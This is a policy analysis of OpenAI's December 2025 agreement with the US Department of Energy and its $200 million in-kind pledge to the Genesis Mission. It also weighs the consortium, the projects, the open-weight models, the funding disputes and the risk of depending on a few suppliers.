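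OpenAI's announcement has "Deepening our collaboration" in its title, and readers who saw only the title could easily think that new projects had begun. The text more cautiously describes the MOU's purpose as to "explore opportunities for further collaborations" on AI and advanced computing. In a filing on the day of the signing, OpenAI had used nearly the same sentence without "explore opportunities", saying it was excited to partner with DOE "to collaborate on AI and advanced computing". The more cautious wording is the better description of an MOU.

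The company put the work under OpenAI for Science, a unit that built research tools and helped scientists use its models. Kevin Weil, the unit's vice president, announced it in September 2025, according to the blog post *OpenAI science division lasted 7 months before Codex won*. He also represented OpenAI at the White House event for the MOUs. Weil left in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). A spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI was moving the unit's work into its model, product and infrastructure groups (Quartz, 2026). Within four months of signing, DOE had lost its most senior contact for the agreement and the unit he ran. The reorganisation may not have harmed the work, since the groups that took it over also build the models, but the agreement defined no projects and so depended heavily on the people managing it.

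### What OpenAI asked of the White House

The filing was a response to OSTP, which had asked in late November how federal policy could speed up American science. OSTP received more than 12,000 comments, many from scientific societies and research institutions that wanted steadier funding and less regulation (McKenzie, 2026, *Science Community Weighs in on Federal Plans to Accelerate US Innovation*). In its ten-page filing, *Strengthening American Scientific Innovation with AI* (Park, 2025), OpenAI asked for action on training, data, infrastructure and access to AI models.

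Its main request for scientists was a "National Frontier AI Access Allocation", which would give researchers at universities, national laboratories and non-profit institutions time on advanced AI systems, much as astronomers are given telescope time. Access would be easy to get and would cover open-ended exploration as well as defined projects. Chan Park, the company's head of policy for the US and Canada, argued that scientists need to use these systems for a long time to find out how reliable they are. The AI Jam supports that argument, since one day was too short for many of the problems scientists worked on there.

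Park also urged the government to publish more federal data in machine-readable form, with open access as the default for genuine research and protections for privacy and security. He wanted faster cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) and a shared national computing resource for academic researchers. He also proposed that the government invest in, or buy capacity from, projects such as Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre programme. Part of Stargate could serve DOE researchers.

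Several of these ideas would help scientists whichever company's models they used, and would also bring customers, data and public money for computing to OpenAI. The comparison to telescope time is flattering, because the observatories that allocate it are mostly public or non-profit, while the government would have to buy much of the proposed AI allocation from a few companies, including OpenAI.

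### A quick start or publicity

Gil told Congress that DOE needed partnerships on a new scale because private companies carry out nearly 70% of the country's research and development. He argued for moving fast, saying "we just have to act like our lives depend on it". An MOU suits that approach because the two sides can sign it before settling a budget or the ownership of inventions. It also let DOE bring in newcomers such as Radical AI, which had no active project with the department. After the White House meeting, Krause praised its focus on execution and the willingness of competitors to work together. DOE continued to take submissions from other organisations into January.

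Most of the criticism was about the order. Teknium of Nous Research, a small AI company, wrote in a post that VentureBeat quoted, "So is this just a subsidy for big labs or what." Representatives Bill Foster and April McClain DeLaney, both Democrats, urged Gil not to limit the partnerships to a select group of companies, and he agreed. Lockwood saw the order as redirecting existing investment.

None of them called the MOUs publicity without obligations, but the public facts lend that view some support. DOE announced no budget, deliverables or dates for any of the 24 MOUs. Krause said that participants at the White House had not discussed the first projects or which fields to start with, according to Washington Technology's *Inside the White House meeting on its AI Genesis Mission* (2025). The lack of announced commitments also weakens the subsidy complaint, at least as it applies to the MOUs,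 because an agreement that promises a company nothing can't be much of a subsidy. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) describes a programme in which, by July 2026, companies were contributing in the hope of later revenue rather than winning contracts.

The value of an MOU probably depended on who signed it. Radical AI gained a way to start working with the department. OpenAI already had a model on a Los Alamos supercomputer and working relationships with several laboratories, so it is hard to identify anything new that the MOU allowed it to do. A single channel to the department may have saved it from approaching laboratories one by one. Otherwise, OpenAI's MOU seems to have been mainly publicity, unless later agreements turned it into actual projects.

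### Safety and security conditions

The order sets fairly strict security conditions: DOE must run the platform under federal rules on classified information, cybersecurity and the supply chain, and control which outsiders can use it. These conditions protect data and computers, and the vetting applies to people and organisations. But the order does not require DOE to test an AI model for accuracy or dangerous capabilities before scientists use it, or to have a person approve an agent's instructions to a robotic laboratory. The 240-day review of robotic laboratories was to include the "technical and operational standards needed", which could cover some of these checks. Biotechnology is one of the mission's priority fields, and Los Alamos had already tried to measure whether a model could help novices with laboratory biology, but the order does not provide for repeating such tests as models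 improve.

Gil told Congress that DOE would restrict access to a model in the same way as the data used to train it, because a model can retain traces of that data. DOE might share models trained only on public scientific data, but it would not release models containing classified information to private companies. MeriTalk reported that he also planned to use several models for separate fields, partly to stop sensitive information from spreading between them.

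That rule works well for models that DOE trains. It does not settle questions such as whether a company may keep, or train on, unpublished results that a scientist enters into its model. The AI Jam's organisers dealt with this by excluding sensitive questions and reviewing the record before the companies could use it. Routine research would need standing terms, which the order leaves to the data-use and model-sharing agreements that DOE has yet to write under section 5.

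OpenAI has disclosed no specific safety conditions in the MOU. The company promises only that later agreements will ensure that projects are "clearly scoped and governed". In January 2025, it offered more concrete safeguards for nuclear security work with the three NNSA laboratories: case-by-case review of uses and advice from researchers with security clearances. Its announcement of the MOU does not extend these safeguards to the other 14 laboratories.

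## What OpenAI and other companies committed to the Genesis Mission in 2026

The MOUs of December 2025 did not specify what each company would contribute. Over the next ten months, DOE set up a body to organise its partners, published the problems it wanted to solve, and announced pledges with dollar values, including $200 million from OpenAI.

### The consortium and the challenges

DOE launched the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026 as a single point of contact between the laboratories and outside organisations. According to the launch announcement, which the University of Washington quoted, the consortium matches potential partners, publicises funding competitions, signs agreements and tracks how projects turn out. Its working groups cover AI models, data standards, computing and robotics. Interested companies can write to DOE's partnerships office, sign up for the consortium's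 emails and respond to its funding calls.

By July the consortium's members were the 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropies. In November Gil put the number of participating organisations at around 70 (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). OpenAI was one of 66 names on DOE's list of partner organisations in June, but the consortium had only 41 outside members a month later, so being listed does not prove membership. OpenAI's later pledge to the consortium is better evidence that it is taking part.

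On 12 February, DOE published 26 challenges for the partners to work on. Zhang (2026), in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*, described them as "lighthouse challenges" that the laboratories would try to solve with AI. Other federal agencies added their own in July. DOE's web page *The Genesis Mission* (2025), which the department keeps up to date, now groups the challenges into energy, nuclear science, national security, advanced technology and health.

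### The pledges of July and October

On 22 July 2026, at the first Genesis Mission Summit, DOE announced more than $800 million in commitments from consortium members. The Department of Energy (2026) included computing credits, access to AI models, cloud infrastructure, scientific expertise, research partnerships and direct funding in the total, but did not say how much was cash. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Google committed $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the small pieces of text by which companies measure and charge for the use of a model. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) covers the much larger federal commitments, which came from more than 15 agencies.

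The next total for company contributions appeared on 8 October in a White House fact sheet, *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026). The total was $2.4 billion in computing resources and technology support from 11 industry partners, according to *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026), a summary by the news agency IANS.

| Company | Pledge | Share of the total |
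|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion | 42% |
| AMD | $500 million | 21% |
| OpenAI | $200 million | 8% |
| Anthropic | $150 million | 6% |
| Google | $150 million | 6% |
| Six others, including Amazon Web Services and Micron | about $400 million | 17% |

OpenAI's pledge is the third largest, and the largest from a company known mainly for its AI models. The five companies named in the table pledged a total of $2 billion, though some coverage credited them with the whole $2.4 billion.

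The July and October totals also should not be added together, because the October figure probably includes pledges that companies had already made in July. The sum would be $3.2 billion, but in late November Wilkinson put the combined industry commitments at $2.5 billion. Part of the difference may be July money that came from non-profits and philanthropies. Google's $150 million could include its earlier $40 million, and it is unclear how much of OpenAI's $200 million was new in October.

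### What $200 million in credits is worth

The October pledges are in-kind commitments of AI tools and computing credits, which the companies valued themselves. That makes the figures hard to compare with cash. As an invented example, suppose a company gives away credits worth $200 million at its normal prices, and each dollar of use costs it 40 cents to provide. The company could announce a $200 million commitment, but the gift would cost it at most $80 million, or $40 million if scientists used only half the credits before they expired. If the laboratories would otherwise have spent only $30 million of their own money on the same service, the gift would save them $30 million.

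Cash is also more flexible than credits. A laboratory can use cash to hire a postdoctoral researcher, repair an instrument or buy a competitor's model, but it can presumably use OpenAI's credits only for OpenAI's products.

Nvidia will spread its $1 billion in commitments over five years (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*), which comes to about $200 million a year. OpenAI's pledge matches that rate if it covers a single year, but comes to $40 million a year if it covers five. Nvidia's money is also meant for university research, quantum computing and cloud providers that serve the government, so not all of it is for Genesis scientists. Nvidia has not said how much will go to each.

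A credit also does not guarantee that a computer will be free when a scientist needs it. Constantin (2026), in *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research*, wrote, "Credits are not capacity", and pointed out that the companies sell the same machine time to paying customers. Nobody had explained how the companies would reserve any of it for science. In this respect, the pledge differs from the allocation of AI time for researchers that OpenAI had asked the White House for in December 2025.

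Wilkinson, Constantin and IANS do not report which OpenAI models the $200 million covers, which scientists can use them or when the offer ends. OpenAI's terms are also hard to find. In mid-November the four newest posts on its *Science* page were about other matters. In one of them, on 16 November, OpenAI offered 200,000 academic researchers worldwide free access to its most advanced models. That offer helps to show how much the value of an in-kind contribution depends on the price used to calculate it. A year of access for all the researchers would be valued at $48 million at $20 a month each, or $480 million at $200 a month. OpenAI's short description of the offer does not connect it to the Genesis Mission.

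### The projects

DOE pays for the research itself through competitions, the first of which offered $293 million. DOE required large teams to include an industry partner and encouraged small teams to find one (Wilkinson). Scientists submitted more than 5,000 proposals, the biggest response in the department's history, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026).

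The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 winning projects from July. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. Although companies lead few projects, 157 companies take part in at least one, compared with 142 universities. AIP put DOE's own funding for the awards at over $250 million, an average of about $900,000 per project. The typical award is probably smaller, because one project is to receive $60 million over three years. That project aims to use AI to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply.

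In October DOE added six more projects of the same kind and 12 larger "Phase II" awards worth $159 million, or about $13 million each. It gives the first-year total as 297, but its figures add up to 296. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the Phase II teams' plans. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed simulation of its SPARC fusion device. The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold for training models. MIT will combine AI with calculations of how quarks and gluons interact, and Fermilab will design chips that survive in space and under radiation.

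None of these descriptions mentions OpenAI, and there seems to be no public record of a Genesis project that lists the company as a partner or of a result obtained with its pledged credits. Nvidia, however, says it is a collaborator on several of the Phase II awards. Scientists may still be using OpenAI's models. DOE promised the July winners access to its platform, including "advanced AI models and software made available through industry partners", and a team that gets a model this way has no reason to list the supplier as a partner. It is also early, as the October pledge is only two months old and the July selections only opened negotiations that DOE could still cancel.

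Gil said in October that the Phase II teams had "already demonstrated what is possible", but DOE's announcement describes plans and contains no measurements. The programme's published achievements so far are mostly counts of money, members and projects, which are reasonable to report after one year but do not show whether DOE is on course to double scientific productivity.

### DOE's own open models

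On 7 August 2026 DOE launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative. DOE plans to work with companies, national laboratories and universities to develop a family of open-weight models for science, according to DeepTech's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers, adapt it and keep using it indefinitely. OpenAI's main models are closed, meaning the company keeps control of the weights and most customers send their questions to its servers.

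Open weights solve several practical problems for a laboratory. Unpublished data can stay on the laboratory's own machines. A scientist can rerun an analysis years later with the same model, which may be impossible once a company has withdrawn the version used. The laboratory can also keep working if a supplier raises its prices or ends its free credits.

The initiative gives DOE an alternative to closed models, and some bargaining power if the new models turn out well enough for scientists to choose them. DOE is not giving up closed models, since it accepted $200 million from OpenAI two months later. Under Gil's rule that access to a model should be as restricted as its training data, DOE cannot openly release a model trained on sensitive material. Open weights make the laboratories less dependent on OpenAI, but the laboratories still depend on chipmakers for hardware. Nvidia and AMD account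 for more than 60% of the October pledges, and Nvidia is helping to build DOE's largest supercomputer for science at Argonne.

### Whether Genesis takes money from other research

Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reported in June that critics have said since the launch that the mission's aims are hard to reconcile with the administration's cuts to science agencies. In Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, Asad Ramzanali, chief of staff at the White House science office under President Biden, said Genesis should be one part of federal research and not a substitute for other agencies' work. Reports in the autumn accused Gil's office of diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil disputed this in an interview with Zhang published on 20 November.

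The question is hard to settle partly because "diverting" could mean several things. DOE could cancel a grant and give the money to a Genesis team. It could attach the Genesis name to AI research it was already funding, in which case nobody would lose anything. Or it could leave existing grants alone but favour AI in new competitions, so that other fields shrink gradually. Even if DOE denied cancelling grants, it could still be favouring AI in new competitions. To settle the question, DOE would have to publish its spending by field before and after the launch, with the relabelled projects marked.

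Some competition for money is likely, because when the total budget is fixed, extra money for Genesis has to come from something else. Looking back on the first year with Wilkinson, Gil said the programme was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having" and that he had spent many months making his case to Congress. He also wants a law to make the mission permanent. Both chambers have rejected the White House's request for a separate $1.2 billion budget for DOE's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee's draft from November would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. Until Congress passes a budget, the department is operating at 2026 funding levels under a temporary measure that expires on 11 December.

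The companies' credits cannot fill that gap. They might save a laboratory the cost of an AI subscription, but they do not pay for staff or for running an X-ray source. Gil also said that preparing the laboratories' datasets for AI still needs "a huge amount of effort", and much of that work falls to people who know how the data were collected.

### Who sets the agenda

Jeannot (2026), a computer scientist at the French institute Inria, makes a broader objection in *The Industrialization of Research*. He argues that science benefits when thousands of researchers follow their own curiosity, and gives penicillin as an example of a discovery nobody had planned. He writes that Genesis reflects the priorities of a few political and industrial actors. Governments steer it towards security and competitiveness, while companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI have an interest in problems that suit large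 computers and might make money. Once most of the money and equipment go to those problems, other questions become slower and harder to study, even if nobody forbids them. His main example is climate science, which he says the programme deliberately leaves out.

The facts support some of this. Climate is not among DOE's five themes. AIP reported that the Defense Department expects to commit over $200 million in 2026 funds and over $1.3 billion later. Together, that would be about 30% of the $5 billion if the White House counted all of it. The industry-partner rule also means a large team cannot compete unless a company is interested in its question.

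But Jeannot overstates his case in places. He describes an infrastructure costing "tens of billions of dollars", while the announced federal and industry commitments total about $7.5 billion. Universities lead most of the July projects, and MIT's work on quarks and gluons has no obvious commercial or military use. Another Phase II project is about geothermal energy, so low-carbon research has not disappeared, although this is not climate research. Gil replied to Wilkinson that DOE had tried "to bring all the stakeholders to the table", including universities and philanthropies. That fairly describes who takes part, but it doesn't answer the complaint about who chose the themes. His reply would be more convincing if DOE set aside money for large teams that don't include a company.

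### Dependence on a few suppliers

When its free credits run out, a team that has spent two years building its software around one company's model has to pay the normal price or rebuild. This risk is concentrated among the five largest donors, which account for about 83% of the October total.

Jeannot also raises a scientific concern, which is that AI agents check the results in a closed research loop. If two independent checkers each miss one error in ten, both will miss only one error in a hundred. But if both run on the same model and share its blind spots, the second may catch almost none of the errors the first missed, and the combined miss rate stays close to one in ten. Missed errors can then enter the next model's training data.

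DOE has partial answers to both problems. When it announced the MOUs, it said that products made for the mission must work with different suppliers' technology, and it has pledges from three competing developers of AI models. A team could use Anthropic's or Google's model to check work done with OpenAI's. Models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes, so experiments and human review remain necessary. Whether teams do this will depend on how DOE hands out the credits, because a team that receives credits from only one company will not have a choice of supplier.
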